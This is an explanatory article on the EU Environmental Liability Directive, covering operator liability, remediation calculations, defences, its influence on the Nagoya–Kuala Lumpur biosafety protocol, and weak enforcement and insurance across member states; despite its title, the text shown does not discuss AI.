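# The EU Environmental Liability Directive as a model for AI harm liability

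## What does the Environmental Liability Directive require of operators?

The Environmental Liability Directive is a European Union law under which businesses that cause serious damage to protected wildlife, water or land must repair it at their own expense. The law, *Directive 2004/35/CE of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2004), has applied since 30 April 2007. A directive sets a result that member states must achieve and leaves them to write the national rules, so a company in Spain or Poland follows the Spanish or Polish law that implements it.

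The directive was a response to contaminated land and the accelerating loss of biodiversity. The proposal for it cited some 300,000 definitely or potentially contaminated sites, according to the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Estimates covering only some countries and sites put the cleanup cost at €55 billion to €106 billion. Most national laws let the authorities decide whether a polluter had to repair anything. When they didn't require it, either taxpayers paid for the repair or the damage remained. Wildlife had the weakest protection, since a few countries, such as Ireland, had provisions on repairing damage to it, but none had a full liability system for such damage.

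The directive rests on the polluter pays principle, under which the person responsible for pollution pays to prevent, manage and clean it up. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development introduced the principle in 1972 in the context of international trade, according to *Who is liable for environmental harm?* (2025), a legal analysis by the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental citizens' organisations. The principle is now in Article 191(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Its reasoning is partly about fairness, but in the directive's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, the European Union gave deterrence as the aim, because operators who expect to pay for damage have a reason to reduce the risk of it.

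The duty to repair is a form of administrative liability, so the operator owes it to a public authority. Civil liability is a duty to compensate a person who has suffered harm, which that person usually enforces in court. One accident can give rise to both. If a factory's solvent kills the fish in a protected river and ruins a fish farm downstream, the farmer may sue for lost income under national civil law, while the authority orders the factory to restore the river. The directive governs only the restoration order. The European Commission likens the authority to a trustee acting on behalf of the environment, which cannot bring a claim itself.

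### Two tiers of liability

Article 2(6) defines an operator as any person, private or public, who operates or controls an occupational activity, including the holder of a permit for it. The activity need not make a profit, or even be legal. The European Commission explains that an illegal landfill counts, but a private individual's recreation does not. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in Case C-297/19 that public bodies can also be liable for their statutory tasks, such as running a pumping station to drain farmland.

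The extent of an operator's liability depends on the activity. Annex III lists hazardous activities, many of which already need a permit under other EU laws. They include operating large industrial installations, managing waste, discharging into water, making and storing dangerous chemicals, transporting dangerous goods, and working with genetically modified organisms. Under Article 3(1)(a), operators of these activities are strictly liable for damage to protected species and natural habitats, water and land. The authority has to establish that the activity caused the damage, but it does not have to prove intention or negligence.

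Under Article 3(1)(b), all other operators are liable only for damage to protected species and habitats, and only if they were at fault or negligent. A hotel that carelessly destroys the breeding site of a protected bird is liable under the directive. If the same hotel pollutes a stream without harming protected species or habitats, it can be liable only under national law.

The list in Annex III gives firms certainty, since one that holds a relevant permit knows that strict liability applies to the permitted activity. The European Environmental Bureau objects that the list omits fracking, oil pipelines, coal mining and aquaculture, so their operators face strict liability only where another item covers them. Article 16 allows member states to adopt stricter rules, and Hungary, for example, has applied strict liability to activities outside the annex.

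### From the first threat to the final bill

If a storage tank at a chemical works, an activity listed in Annex III of the directive, begins to corrode above a protected wetland, the operator's duties start before anything leaks. Article 5 requires an operator to take preventive measures without delay, and without waiting for an order, once there is an imminent threat of environmental damage, meaning a sufficient likelihood that it will occur in the near future. In this case, the operator might have to empty the tank. If the threat persists, the operator must inform the competent authority, the public body that each member state designates to apply the directive. The authority can demand information, give instructions or take the preventive measures itself.

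If the chemical does reach the wetland, the directive applies only when the damage is significant, and the test differs with the resource:

- For protected species and habitats, there must be significant adverse effects on reaching or maintaining a "favourable conservation status", which broadly means a population or habitat that can sustain itself in the long term.
- For water, there must be a significant adverse effect on its ecological, chemical or quantitative status, or its ecological potential, as EU water law defines them. Marine waters have a comparable test.
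- For land, contamination must create a significant risk to human health. Harm to the soil alone is not enough.

Authorities measure damage to wildlife against the baseline condition, which Article 2(14) defines as the condition the resource would have been in at the time if the damage had not occurred, estimated from the best information available. This counterfactual can differ from the site's state the day before the accident or in its best year. If drought was already reducing a wetland's bird population, the authority has to compare the surviving birds with the smaller population that drought alone would have left. Annex I calls for measurable data, such as the number of individuals, the area they cover, their rarity and their capacity to recover. Member states need not treat a decline as significant if it is smaller than normal natural fluctuations, or if the species will soon recover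 unaided. Damage with a proven effect on human health always counts as significant.

Once damage occurs, Article 6 requires the operator to notify the authority without delay, contain the pollution and carry out repairs. Under Article 7, the operator proposes the repair measures, and the authority decides which to adopt after hearing from the people on whose land the work would take place, among others.

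Article 11 makes the authority responsible for establishing who caused the damage, assessing how significant it is and determining the remedy. Under Articles 5(4) and 6(3), the authority must require the operator to act, which removes the discretion that most national laws had allowed. It may carry out repairs itself as a last resort, for example when the operator refuses or nobody can identify the operator. The European Environmental Bureau considers it a serious weakness that the burden of proof lies with the authority. Article 11(2) partly addresses this by letting the authority require the operator to carry out an assessment and hand over data, but the authority must still establish which operator caused the damage.

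Under Article 8, the operator bears the costs, including those of the physical work, assessment, monitoring, administration and legal enforcement. An authority that has paid for measures itself must recover the money, though it may decide not to pursue the full amount when recovery would cost more than it brings in. Under Article 10, the authority has five years to start proceedings from the date the work is completed or the liable person is identified, whichever is later.

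People outside the authority can ask it to act. Under Article 12, anyone whom the damage affects or is likely to affect, or who has a sufficient interest in the decision, may submit observations and request action. Environmental NGOs that meet the requirements of national law automatically have such an interest. The European Union's stated reason for including them was that individuals will not always act, or be able to act, to protect an interest as widely shared as the environment. If a request plausibly shows that damage exists, the authority must consider it, hear the operator and give reasons for its decision. Article 13 lets the same people and groups challenge the authority's decision, or its failure to act, before a court or another independent body. In Case C-529/15, the Court of Justice ruled that national law could not deny these powers to holders of fishing rights. However, member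 states may withhold the right to request action when damage is only a threat, and ten have done so.

### Three kinds of remediation

For water, species and habitats, Annex II sets the goal of returning the environment to its baseline condition. Primary remediation is work to restore the damaged resource itself. If that falls short, complementary remediation provides a similar level of natural resources or services, at another site where appropriate. Services are the functions that a resource performs for other parts of nature or the public, such as filtering water or supplying it for drinking. Compensatory remediation makes up for interim losses, meaning the services that nature and the public go without until recovery.

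A case of groundwater pollution in Italy shows how an authority turns these categories into quantities. Andreotti (2022) set out the calculation for ISPRA, the national environmental research institute, in *A case study of groundwater damage (under ELD)*. In 1987, well checks revealed chlorinated solvents in the deep aquifer that supplied several municipalities, which then banned drinking the water and arranged another supply. Investigators traced the pollution to an aluminium goods plant that used the solvents as degreasers. Someone had deliberately discharged them through a rainwater sump and buried drums of waste. The main solvent, perchloroethylene, is denser than water and dissolves poorly, so it sinks to the bottom of an aquifer and contaminates it for a very long time. Thirty years after the discovery, the pollution covered almost 14 square kilometres.

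Primary remediation of the deep aquifer was not feasible, so the first task was to size the complementary measures. Andreotti multiplied the area by an average aquifer thickness of 20 metres and by 0.15, a coefficient for the share of the ground's volume that yields water:

14,000,000 m² × 20 m × 0.15 = 42,000,000 m³

The operator would have to treat the same volume of contaminated groundwater at other polluted sites, preferably in the same region and where the public would otherwise have paid for the clean-up.

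The compensatory measures concerned drinking water that had been unusable from 2009 to 2018. Groundwater moving at 5 kilometres a year through a cross-section of 0.02 square kilometres, with the same factor of 0.15 for the pore space, amounts to 150 million cubic metres over ten years. Subtracting the 42 million already counted in the first calculation leaves 108 million. At the local water company's minimum tariff of €0.3887 per cubic metre, the loss is €41,979,600. The operator would have to provide projects costing that amount to protect groundwater and improve its services, in other areas if necessary.

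Annex II sets an order of preference for the two calculations. Authorities must first consider replacing what was lost with the same kind of resource, here one volume of water with another, and they use other methods, such as monetary valuation, when that is not possible. The monetary value only determines the size of the remediation project and is not paid to members of the public as compensation. It is also sensitive to its inputs. Andreotti estimated that the groundwater moves at 5 to 14 kilometres a year and used the lowest speed. The same calculation with the highest speed would put the loss at about €147 million. The European Commission reports that the Italian authorities required both complementary and compensatory remediation, and that the work is continuing.

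To illustrate equivalence, suppose the leak from the invented chemical works halves the services of ten hectares of wetland for six years, after which they return to the baseline. One hectare-year is the full services of one healthy hectare for one year.

- Loss: 10 hectares × 0.5 × 6 years = 30 hectare-years.
- Gain from restoring poor-quality wetland elsewhere, if this adds 0.3 of full services for 20 years: 0.3 × 20 = 6 hectare-years per hectare.
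- Area that the operator owes: 30 ÷ 6 = 5 hectares.

This calculation leaves out discounting, which gives later benefits less weight than earlier ones. Annex II calls for measures that reflect time preferences, and discounting would raise the area above five hectares because the project's gains arrive more slowly than the losses did. A slower recovery would also raise it. If the wetland took 12 years instead of six to return to its baseline, with half its services missing throughout, the operator would owe ten hectares.

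Before the directive, no member state imposed liability for compensatory remediation, and only Germany imposed it for complementary remediation, in a limited form. The directive can make repair much more expensive. The European Commission cites a 2010 French government paper on a fire at a manufacturing site that released pesticides, where repair would have cost just over €10,000 under other national law and €4 million under the directive. For a bleach leak from a paper manufacturer, the estimates were €42,700 under other national law and between €140,000 and €400,000 under the directive.

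An authority may let the operator stop remediation before the baseline is restored if no significant risk to human health, water or protected species and habitats remains and the cost of continuing would be disproportionate to the environmental benefit. The duty is much narrower for land damage. The operator must remove any significant risk to human health, given the site's current or approved use, but does not have to take complementary or compensatory measures.

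### Defences and limits

An operator with a valid defence must still take preventive or remedial measures but does not have to bear their cost. Article 8(3) contains two defences that every member state must allow. The operator must prove either that a third party caused the damage despite appropriate safety measures, or that the damage resulted from following a compulsory order from a public authority, other than an order issued in response to the operator's own emission or incident. The state must then help the operator recover its costs.

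Article 8(4) lets member states adopt two further defences. The permit defence covers an emission or event that a permit expressly authorised, provided the operator fully complied with the permit's conditions. The state-of-the-art defence covers an activity that was not considered likely to cause environmental damage according to the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Under either defence, the operator must show that it was not at fault or negligent, and it is relieved only of the cost of repair, not of prevention. The European Commission counts 16 member states with the permit defence and 14 with the state-of-the-art defence, some of them in limited form. Strict liability is weaker in those countries because a careful operator can leave the public to pay for repair. However, in Case C-529/15 the Court of Justice rejected national rules that automatically excluded damage merely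 because the activity had a permit.

Article 4 of the directive excludes damage caused by war or exceptional natural events, activities that mainly serve national defence, and incidents covered by certain international conventions, such as those on oil spills and nuclear accidents. The directive covers diffuse pollution, which comes from many scattered sources, only if the authority can link the damage to individual operators. The European Union conceded in the recitals that liability is unsuitable where no such link exists, because it requires an identifiable polluter, concrete and quantifiable damage, and a causal connection between them.

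The directive also does not give anyone a right to compensation. People with injuries, damaged property or lost income must rely on national civil law or international agreements (Article 3(3) and the recitals).

Old pollution is largely exempt as well. Under Article 17, the directive does not apply to damage from an emission, event or incident before 30 April 2007, to damage from an activity that had finished by then, or to damage that comes to light more than 30 years after its cause. The operator of a plant that opened earlier can still be liable for what the plant does after that date. In the Italian groundwater case, the solvents escaped decades earlier and Italy has chosen to apply the remediation rules retroactively, so the case is a better guide to the method of repair than to the minimum the directive covers.

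The directive does not require operators to hold financial security, meaning insurance, a guarantee or a fund that would pay if they could not. Article 14 only requires member states to encourage a market for these products. Some states, including Spain and Portugal, have made security compulsory for certain activities. Elsewhere, an authority that repairs the damage itself may be unable to recover its costs because the operator is insolvent.

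## How much of the directive did the biosafety protocol copy?

The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol, a 2010 treaty on damage from genetically modified organisms, took its central mechanism from the directive. A public authority orders an operator to prevent or repair environmental damage, and can make the operator pay. Most of the details differ. The protocol defines operators more broadly, has no compensatory remediation, and leaves defences, time limits and cost caps to national law.

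The protocol supplements the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a 2000 treaty under the UN Convention on Biological Diversity. The Cartagena Protocol regulates cross-border movement of living modified organisms, such as seeds, which have a new combination of genetic material obtained through modern biotechnology.

### From Article 27 to a duty to respond

Liability was one of the most controversial issues in the Cartagena negotiations, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Negotiation history of the Supplementary Protocol*. Governments disagreed about whether the treaty should include liability rules, and some argued that even with a consensus there was too little time to draft rules on such a complex subject. Article 27 postponed the dispute by committing the parties (the states and organisations that join the treaty) to begin work on international liability rules at their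 first meeting and to try to finish within four years.

That meeting took place in Kuala Lumpur in February 2004, two months before the EU adopted the directive. *Nagoya-KL Supplementary Protocol* (Nijar and Gan, 2012), a record of the talks by two members of Malaysia's delegation, reports that developing countries, including Ethiopia, India, Colombia and Namibia, first asked for a binding civil liability regime. This would have let farmers sue under internationally agreed rules if an imported organism contaminated their crops. Japan, Brazil and Paraguay preferred a non-binding instrument. The EU, Switzerland and New Zealand proposed a compromise, with binding rules for the administrative part and non-binding rules for civil claims.

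The EU had little room to accept more than an administrative scheme. The European Commission explained in EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2011)130* (2011) that member states had instructed it to secure a result that required no new or amended substantive rules on civil liability. An administrative scheme met that condition because the EU already had one.

At a meeting in Bonn in May 2008, the parties agreed to work towards a treaty based on administrative liability, with a single binding article on civil liability and non-binding guidelines. The African Group later said that it had accepted this only because the civil liability rules could be developed further.

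A smaller negotiating group then met four times, and the talks nearly failed over financial security. Brazil, Mexico, Paraguay and South Africa resisted a clause recognising each country's right to demand it. Brazil argued that the requirement would break world trade rules and that no insurer offered such cover. Malaysia replied that developing countries needed assurance that the company, not the government, would pay for any damage. Under the compromise in Article 10, parties "retain the right" to require security, in line with their other international obligations. The group finished on 11 October 2010, and the parties adopted the protocol in Nagoya four days later.

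### The two texts side by side

| Point | The directive | The protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Measurable harm to protected species and habitats, water or land | Measurable or otherwise observable harm to the conservation and sustainable use of biodiversity, taking account of risks to human health |
| Significance | A separate test for each resource | An open list of factors, such as lasting change and lost goods and services |
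| Operator | Whoever operates or controls the occupational activity | Whoever directly or indirectly controls the organism, as national law determines |
| Standard of liability | Strict for listed activities, including work with genetically modified organisms; otherwise fault-based, for species and habitats only | No proof of fault required, but national law may add exemptions |
| Preventive duty | Applies when damage is imminent | Applies when damage is sufficiently likely |
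| Role of the authority | Identifies the operator, assesses the damage, decides the remedy and must normally recover its costs | Has the same first three tasks and a right to recover its costs |
| Remediation | Primary, complementary and compensatory | Restoration, or replacement where restoration is impossible |
| Exemptions | Specified exclusions and defences | Natural disasters, war and any others that national law allows |
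| Financial security | States must encourage a market for it | States may require it |
| Civil claims | Outside the directive | States must apply or develop civil liability law for related injury and property damage |

The protocol matches the directive most closely on the authority's role. Article 5(2) of the protocol and Article 11(2) of the directive assign the authority the same three tasks in the same order. Both laws also let the authority carry out the measures itself if the operator fails to act, and both let the operator challenge an order. However, the protocol does not include the directive's rule that affected people and environmental groups can request action.

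The protocol covers more of nature than the directive but fewer causes of harm. If an imported modified grass displaced a common wild plant that no EU law protects, the loss could qualify as damage under the protocol. The directive would not cover that loss unless the grass also harmed a protected species or habitat, or another resource that the directive covers. But the protocol applies only to organisms that originate in a cross-border movement, so it does not cover a crop that a company develops and plants in one country.

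The EU tried to narrow this difference by proposing that each country decide which components of biodiversity the duty to respond would cover. This would have accommodated the directive's limited list of species and habitats. India and Norway objected, and the final article on response measures omits the proposal. The protocol does let parties use criteria from their own law to address damage within their territory. That gives some support to the European Commission's position that the directive already covers the protocol's liability provisions, although the definitions of damage still differ.

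The rules on repair differ most over interim losses. In the earlier wetland example, the operator owed five hectares of restoration elsewhere for six years of reduced services. If a modified organism had caused the same loss and the wetland had then recovered fully, the protocol would require nothing for those six years. The protocol also aims to restore the condition "that existed before the damage occurred", or the nearest equivalent, while the directive's baseline is the condition that would have existed without the damage. For a wetland already declining because of drought, the protocol's target could therefore be a healthier state than the directive's.

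National law settles many of the remaining questions. Parties decide how to establish causation (Article 4), which exemptions to allow (Article 6), how long an authority has to act (Article 7) and whether to cap the costs it can recover (Article 8). Two countries could therefore both comply with the protocol and still reach opposite results on the same facts. One might make a seed company pay the full cost of damage from an organism that regulators had approved, while the other might excuse the company because of the approval.

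Article 12, on civil liability, is similarly flexible. Parties must aim to provide adequate rules for injury and property damage associated with damage to biodiversity, but they can do this by continuing to apply their general civil law. The article sets no common standard of liability and creates no international right to sue.

### An operator anywhere in the supply chain

Article 2 of the protocol defines an operator as "any person in direct or indirect control of the living modified organism". National law may include, among others, the permit holder, the person who placed the organism on the market, and the developer, producer, notifier, exporter, importer, carrier and supplier. A notifier is the person who informs the authorities of a planned import or use.

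The directive also mentions permit holders and notifiers, but it links them to an activity, such as running a plant or releasing an organism. At their third meeting, in June 2010, the protocol's negotiators deliberately replaced references to activities with references to the organism itself. The change matters because a seed can pass through many hands before it does harm, and the person holding it then may have had no influence over the trait that caused the harm.

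Nijar and Gan record a long argument over the definition of "operator". Brazil, China, India, Japan and, at one stage, the EU supported a narrow version, covering the person in operational control of the activity at the time of the incident. India thought "control" without that qualification was too broad. Japan wanted the operator to be someone who could carry out the response. A developer on another continent, for example, cannot easily contain a spill at a port.

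Supporters of the wider version worried that some parties would otherwise escape liability. Malaysia argued that if damage came from an intrinsic quality of a seed, the burden should fall on the seed producer. Switzerland wanted to cover a permit holder who had sold the product and no longer controlled it. Bolivia pointed to gene flow, the natural spread of genes from one population to another, which can continue when nobody is operating anything. The final text includes indirect control and the list of examples, so the wider version largely prevailed.

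The negotiators also disagreed about farmers. India asked to exclude them explicitly, but New Zealand said that large-scale farmers might sometimes need to be liable. The definition of "operator" does not mention farmers. A farmer who plants modified seed has direct control of it and so could be an operator, unless national law provides otherwise.

The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Core Obligations*, an official summary of the protocol, confirms that domestic law determines who the operator is in a particular case. A business is therefore not liable just because it is one of the nine kinds listed. The authority must also identify the operator that caused the damage, so controlling the organism is not enough to make a business liable.

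A developer in one country might sell modified maize seed to an exporter, which ships it to an importer in a second country. If a carrier spills some of it beside a nature reserve and the plants spread, the second country's authority can order the importer to remove them, provided that the country's law names the importer as the operator and treats it as having caused the damage. Another country might choose the carrier, or hold the developer and the carrier responsible together. Article 9 preserves any right the importer has to recover the cost from the others, but it does not create one. The protocol also has no formula for dividing the cost and no system for enforcing an order abroad. It gives legislators a wide choice of liable parties along the supply chain, so the protection it offers depends on whom they choose.

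### Evidence of borrowing

In its proposal for EU ratification, the European Commission called the protocol "largely inspired by" the directive (EU Monitor, *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2012)236*, 2012). The Commission had negotiated the protocol for the EU and was seeking approval for it, so it had a reason to present the treaty as familiar. But Lago Candeira, in a book chapter on the negotiations, also concludes that the EU introduced the administrative approach and based it on the directive.

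At one stage, the draft protocol's list of possible exemptions included all four of the directive's defences. Other liability treaties contain some of these, but the draft's state-of-the-art defence, which covered activities "not considered likely to cause environmental damage", was worded almost identically to the directive's. During the dispute over financial security, the EU also cited the directive as an example of a law with a similar clause.

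The same drafts show how much the other parties changed. Malaysia opposed the permit defence because developing countries rely on the applicant's documents when they approve imports, and it did not think those countries should pay for any clean-up. The negotiators eventually deleted the detailed list and left exemptions to each country. China, Cuba, Panama and Paraguay objected to the term "imminent threat of damage", which the EU wanted to keep. The compromise text refers instead to a "sufficient likelihood" of damage. The directive uses the same phrase to define an imminent threat, but also requires that the damage be expected in the near future.

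Lago Candeira therefore describes the protocol as a "limited transposition" of EU law, and partly a side effect of choices that other regional groups made. This fits the negotiating record better than the claim that the protocol largely copies the directive. The EU supplied the administrative model, which became acceptable to the other groups once the parties could not agree on a civil liability regime. The protocol omits many of that model's detailed rules.

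### Membership and use

The protocol entered into force on 5 March 2018, 90 days after the fortieth ratification. It has 55 parties (54 states and the EU), according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Parties to the Cartagena Protocol and its Supplementary Protocol*. The convention's older factsheet, *The Nagoya—Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress*, gives an outdated figure of 41. Malta joined most recently, in June 2025. The Dutch government's treaty database also lists Tonga, which would make 56, but the convention's lists do not.

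The EU and 23 of its member states make up almost half the parties to the supplementary protocol, so it reaches only a modest number of countries that don't already apply the directive. The Cartagena Protocol itself has 173 parties. Several major producers of genetically modified crops have not joined the supplementary protocol. The United States, Canada and Argentina could not sign it because they never joined the Cartagena Protocol. Brazil signed in 2012 but has not ratified, and China, South Africa and Paraguay have not signed. Malaysia has not signed either, although its delegation was among the strongest advocates of binding rules.

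The protocol still covers these countries' exports to parties, because Article 3 requires parties to apply their implementing laws to damage from organisms that come from non-parties. Mexico, which is a party, could therefore issue an order against a Mexican importer over a spill of Brazilian soybeans there. A spill of Mexican seed in Brazil would fall only under Brazil's own law.

No authority is publicly known to have ordered response measures under the protocol. This may be partly because of a lack of qualifying damage. During the negotiations, Brazil said that living modified organisms had not yet caused any, and Switzerland, which already required financial security for them, reported no real damage either. Within the EU, an authority would in any case issue such an order under the national laws that implement the directive.

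## How well has the directive been enforced?

Most member states have rarely used the directive, although the records are too poor to show exactly how rarely. The European Commission's *REFIT Evaluation of the Environmental Liability Directive* (2016) covered the six years to April 2013. The Commission's July 2026 evaluation extended the count to the end of 2021. Both evaluations rely heavily on reports from national governments.

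### Unreliable counts

Governments counted cases differently. Four, including Germany and Hungary, collected figures for the second period only from June 2019, because EU law had not required any for the previous six years. Some governments ignored threats of damage, while others counted an incident twice if it harmed both land and water. Latvia reported 26 cases after one person polluted roadsides in 26 places with a cyanide compound. Most governments also left out incidents they had handled under other national laws. Since 2019, governments have not had to report the results of remediation, and some reports are less than a page long.

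With those caveats, member states reported 1,388 cases for 2007–2013 and 599 for 2013–2021. Poland and Greece account for 401 of the 599. Croatia, Czechia, Ireland, Malta and the Netherlands reported none in the whole period. These zeros are uncertain, since annexes to the 2026 evaluation list two cases of wildlife damage and a €42,000 clean-up in Malta.

Changes in reporting and in national law account for much of the fall:

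| Country | 2007–2013 | 2013–2021 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | 563 | 15 | The central authority began screening out incidents that did not meet the directive's criteria, and its figures start in 2019 |
| Poland | 506 | 236 | Poland repealed some stricter national provisions in 2014 |
| Italy | Up to 150 | 7 | The first figure includes up to 133 possible threats of damage |
| Germany | 60 | 12 | The second figure starts in 2019 and leaves out 135 cases handled under other laws |
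| Greece | 51 | 165 | Greece invested in training, and officials kept finding hazardous waste in abandoned factories |
| All others | About 60 | 164 | Several countries, including Spain and Portugal, invested in training and methods |

Outside the first four countries, the number of cases roughly tripled. The overall decline is weak evidence that the directive is not very effective, though the European Commission treats it as a sign of this. The low numbers in most countries are stronger evidence, with fifteen member states reporting five cases or fewer in almost 15 years.

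### Successful prevention or underuse?

The European Commission found no evidence that cases are few because companies, fearing a large bill, prevent damage or keep it below the level at which the directive applies. It argues that if prevention explained the low numbers, other incidents of environmental damage would be rare too, and they are not. Danish municipalities recorded 3,114 incidents in about three years from July 2008, yet Denmark has reported only one case under the directive since then. Romania had four cases under the directive between 2007 and 2017, and 1,186 other incidents. The Finnish Environment Institute studied 627 incidents from 2013 to 2019 and found three that could plausibly fall under the directive.

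These figures rule out the claim that damage has become rare. They are weaker evidence against the second version, because most of the incidents may have been minor. German insurers recorded 3,265 environmental claims between 2010 and 2020, but most averaged about €3,300. Finland reported three cases for the second period, so the Finnish study may be evidence of a high threshold more than of neglect by the authorities. The Commission acknowledges that it does not know how many of the other incidents would have qualified.

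Better evidence of underuse comes from cases that authorities recognised as falling under the directive but handled under other laws. Germany did this with 135 of the 147 cases it reported for the second period. In Belgium, acrylonitrile, a toxic chemical, leaked from a train at Wetteren, near Ghent, and polluted the soil and groundwater. An explosion and fire killed one person. The authorities accepted that the directive applied but used other legislation, under which the railway infrastructure company paid more than €4 million.

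### Why authorities use other laws

The directive's threshold of "significant" damage is vague, and some countries have set it very high. Denmark, France and Slovenia have interpreted it to mean severe or almost catastrophic damage to wildlife. Polish authorities have required an effect on a species across all of Poland, the EU or the species' natural range, which a local accident will rarely have.

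Authorities or courts in Estonia, Ireland, Spain, the Netherlands and the Belgian region of Flanders have held that water damage must affect an entire "water body", the unit into which EU law divides rivers and lakes, to qualify under the directive. The average river unit is 1 kilometre long in Denmark and 37 kilometres long in Bulgaria. On this interpretation, a spill that ruins one kilometre of river could qualify in one country but be far too small to qualify in another.

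In March 2021, the Commission issued guidelines stating that local damage can be enough. Courts in Finland and Sweden have applied them. But the guidelines do not bind member states, and Spain and Poland have kept to their narrower interpretations in some cases.

Older national laws are often easier to use than the directive. If a licensed factory leaks, officials usually start with the permit legislation, which lets them suspend the permit or order better equipment without first showing that the damage is significant. Many national laws also set numerical limits for soil and water pollution. A different office may be responsible for the directive, so applying it too can mean running two procedures for one accident.

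Many governments defend their older laws as the stricter rules that Article 16 allows. A national law may be stricter about who is liable, for instance by covering private individuals, but still require less repair than the directive. The European Commission argues that authorities must compare the national law with the directive on the facts of each case, and that the national law is never stricter for damage to water or wildlife. Greece's record suggests that parallel laws reduce use of the directive. Greece has no other specific legislation on preventing and repairing environmental damage, and it has reported 216 cases, more than any country except Poland and Hungary.

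Criminal cases can lead to a payment of money instead of repair of the damage. After a dyke burst at a French sugar refinery and polluted the River Scheldt, the Belgian region of Wallonia claimed €16.8 million for ecological damage, based on the directive's three kinds of remediation. A court in Lille halved the area for which Wallonia could claim and awarded €8.9 million. An appeal was pending when the Commission completed its evaluation.

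Few officials have the expertise for calculations like those in the Italian groundwater case. Where many local authorities share the work, each may get little practice. Governments invest little in training because they have few cases, and untrained officials are less likely to identify new ones.

Operators also have a financial reason to resist the directive, since it can make repair far more expensive, as in the French estimates for a pesticide fire. The operator of an Austrian insecticide plant argued that its chemicals had reached the groundwater before Austria's law implementing the directive took effect in 2009. There was no evidence that any had entered later, so the authority applied the ordinary water law. The operator paid €11.3 million for the clean-up, but the authority could not order complementary or compensatory remediation.

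Authorities rarely order these measures even when they apply the directive. Governments do not have to report on them, but five volunteered information. This information and case studies indicate that operators carried out only primary remediation in the overwhelming majority of cases involving water or wildlife. The European Commission's *Fitness Check of the Polluter Pays Principle (PPP)* (2026), a review of who pays for pollution under 76 EU laws, includes the loss of ecosystem services in the polluter's share of the cost. By that standard, the public bears part of the cost whenever an authority does not order compensatory remediation that is due.

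Cost alone does not explain the omission. A Belgian farmer who polluted a river with herbicide paid an estimated €500,000 for primary remediation. The complementary work, which included a footbridge to keep sediment out of the river, cost an estimated €20,000, and compensatory planting along the river cost €16,250.

### When the operator cannot pay

The European Commission found cases in nine member states in which operators were insolvent or otherwise unable to pay. Taxpayers then covered the cost or the damage remained. No EU-wide statistics exist, but individual bills have been large. At the Talvivaara nickel and zinc mine in Finland, the operator became insolvent and the state spent an estimated €100 million to prevent damage to nearby lakes. Three other insolvent Finnish operators left the state with costs of €27.6 million.

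In Bulgaria, a tank holding 2,663 tonnes of waste trichloroethane, an industrial solvent, began to leak. The operator cooperated at first but then became insolvent, and the authorities claimed €8.6 million from the bankruptcy court for preventive measures. An annex to the evaluation lists the state's spending as €1.2 million, so the larger figure seems to be the amount claimed rather than the amount spent.

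The directive does not make parent companies or executives liable. A corporate group can therefore place a hazardous plant in a subsidiary with few assets and let the subsidiary go bankrupt after an accident. In a May 2021 resolution, the European Parliament asked the Commission to assess whether parent companies should be liable as a backup and whether financial security should be compulsory. In July 2021, the European Court of Auditors reported that the directive applied the polluter pays principle only partially. It recommended that the Commission consider making more use of financial security.

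### The dispute over compulsory cover

Czechia, Portugal, Slovakia and Spain require some operators to hold financial security for liabilities under the directive, and Ireland has a hybrid scheme. In Spain, operators of hazardous activities analyse what could go wrong at their site, and the result determines whether they need security and how much. A free online tool helps them identify scenarios covering 95% of the environmental risks, using a map of natural resources that an accident might affect. It also simulates how a safety measure would change the probability of an accident and the insurance premium, so operators can see a financial return on prevention before any accident happens.

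Supporters of an EU-wide requirement argue that only compulsory cover protects the public from paying for repairs. They also say it would create a market for insurance and build the cost of environmental risk into the price of goods. But in Portugal and Slovakia, where cover is compulsory, the public has still paid at least part of the cost when operators became insolvent. The Commission does not know why the cover did not prevent this. Some operators may have held too little cover or let it lapse, or may have caused the damage through illegal operations.

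The amount of insurance cover matters because a few accidents account for most of the cost. In the first reporting period, 12 governments reported costs for 142 cases, totalling €179.5 million. Five accidents accounted for €173.7 million of this, and the other 137 cases averaged about €42,000 each. If every operator had held a €1 million policy, insurance could have paid for all 137 smaller cases in full, but only about 6% of the total cost.

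Insurers and industry groups oppose an EU-wide requirement. They argue that a single scheme could not suit operators that vary so much in size, sector and country, and that insurers lack the claims data to price the risk, which would raise premiums. They also argue that insurers would become "pseudo-regulators", able to stop a company from operating by refusing to cover it. The Spanish scheme partly addresses the first objection by basing cover on each site's risks. The lack of data is harder to overcome when authorities record so few cases.

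Voluntary insurance has produced very uneven coverage. In Italy, only 0.45% of operators bought environmental insurance in 2021. Most operators in Germany and Austria have some cover through standard business policies, but it excludes damage on their own sites.

The European Commission attributes much of the weakness in the market for environmental liability insurance to poor enforcement. Businesses have little reason to insure against a liability that authorities do not impose, and insurers will not develop policies without demand. Slovenia's leading insurer postponed its plans in 2019 after investigating the market and finding too little demand. A legal requirement to insure would create demand, but it would not make authorities apply the directive. The Commission found no evidence that existing mandatory national schemes unnecessarily burdened business, but it did not decide whether the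 EU should adopt one.

### Requests from environmental groups

Environmental groups can ask a passive authority to act, but the process may be too slow to help. A regional branch of the German conservation group Naturschutzbund Deutschland requested action over damage to a population of black terns, a protected bird, at a sanctuary. The dispute led to the Court of Justice's ruling on farmland drainage in Case C-297/19, which clarified the law. But more than 15 years after the case began, nobody had carried out any repairs, and the colony had fallen from 28 breeding pairs to 15.

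Some groups told the Commission that authorities had made them prove that an operator caused the damage, although the directive asks only for a plausible case that damage exists. Litigation is also a financial risk. In the case of the Austrian insecticide plant, a court ordered the environmental group to pay €3,979.50 in expert fees.

Access to the procedure has improved in one respect. After the Court of Justice ruled in favour of the holder of fishing rights in Case C-529/15, the Commission brought proceedings against 15 member states, and those that had interpreted the right to request action too narrowly revised their laws and policies.

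### Deterrence and the prospect of revision

The European Commission is certain that more operators take preventive measures now than before the directive, but it cannot tell how much of the change the directive caused. Over the same period, the EU and national governments required more operators to hold environmental permits, which impose preventive measures directly. A survey of operators on costs and benefits received only six replies. A better test would compare accident rates at similar plants in countries that enforce the directive to different degrees, but the national figures are too inconsistent for that.

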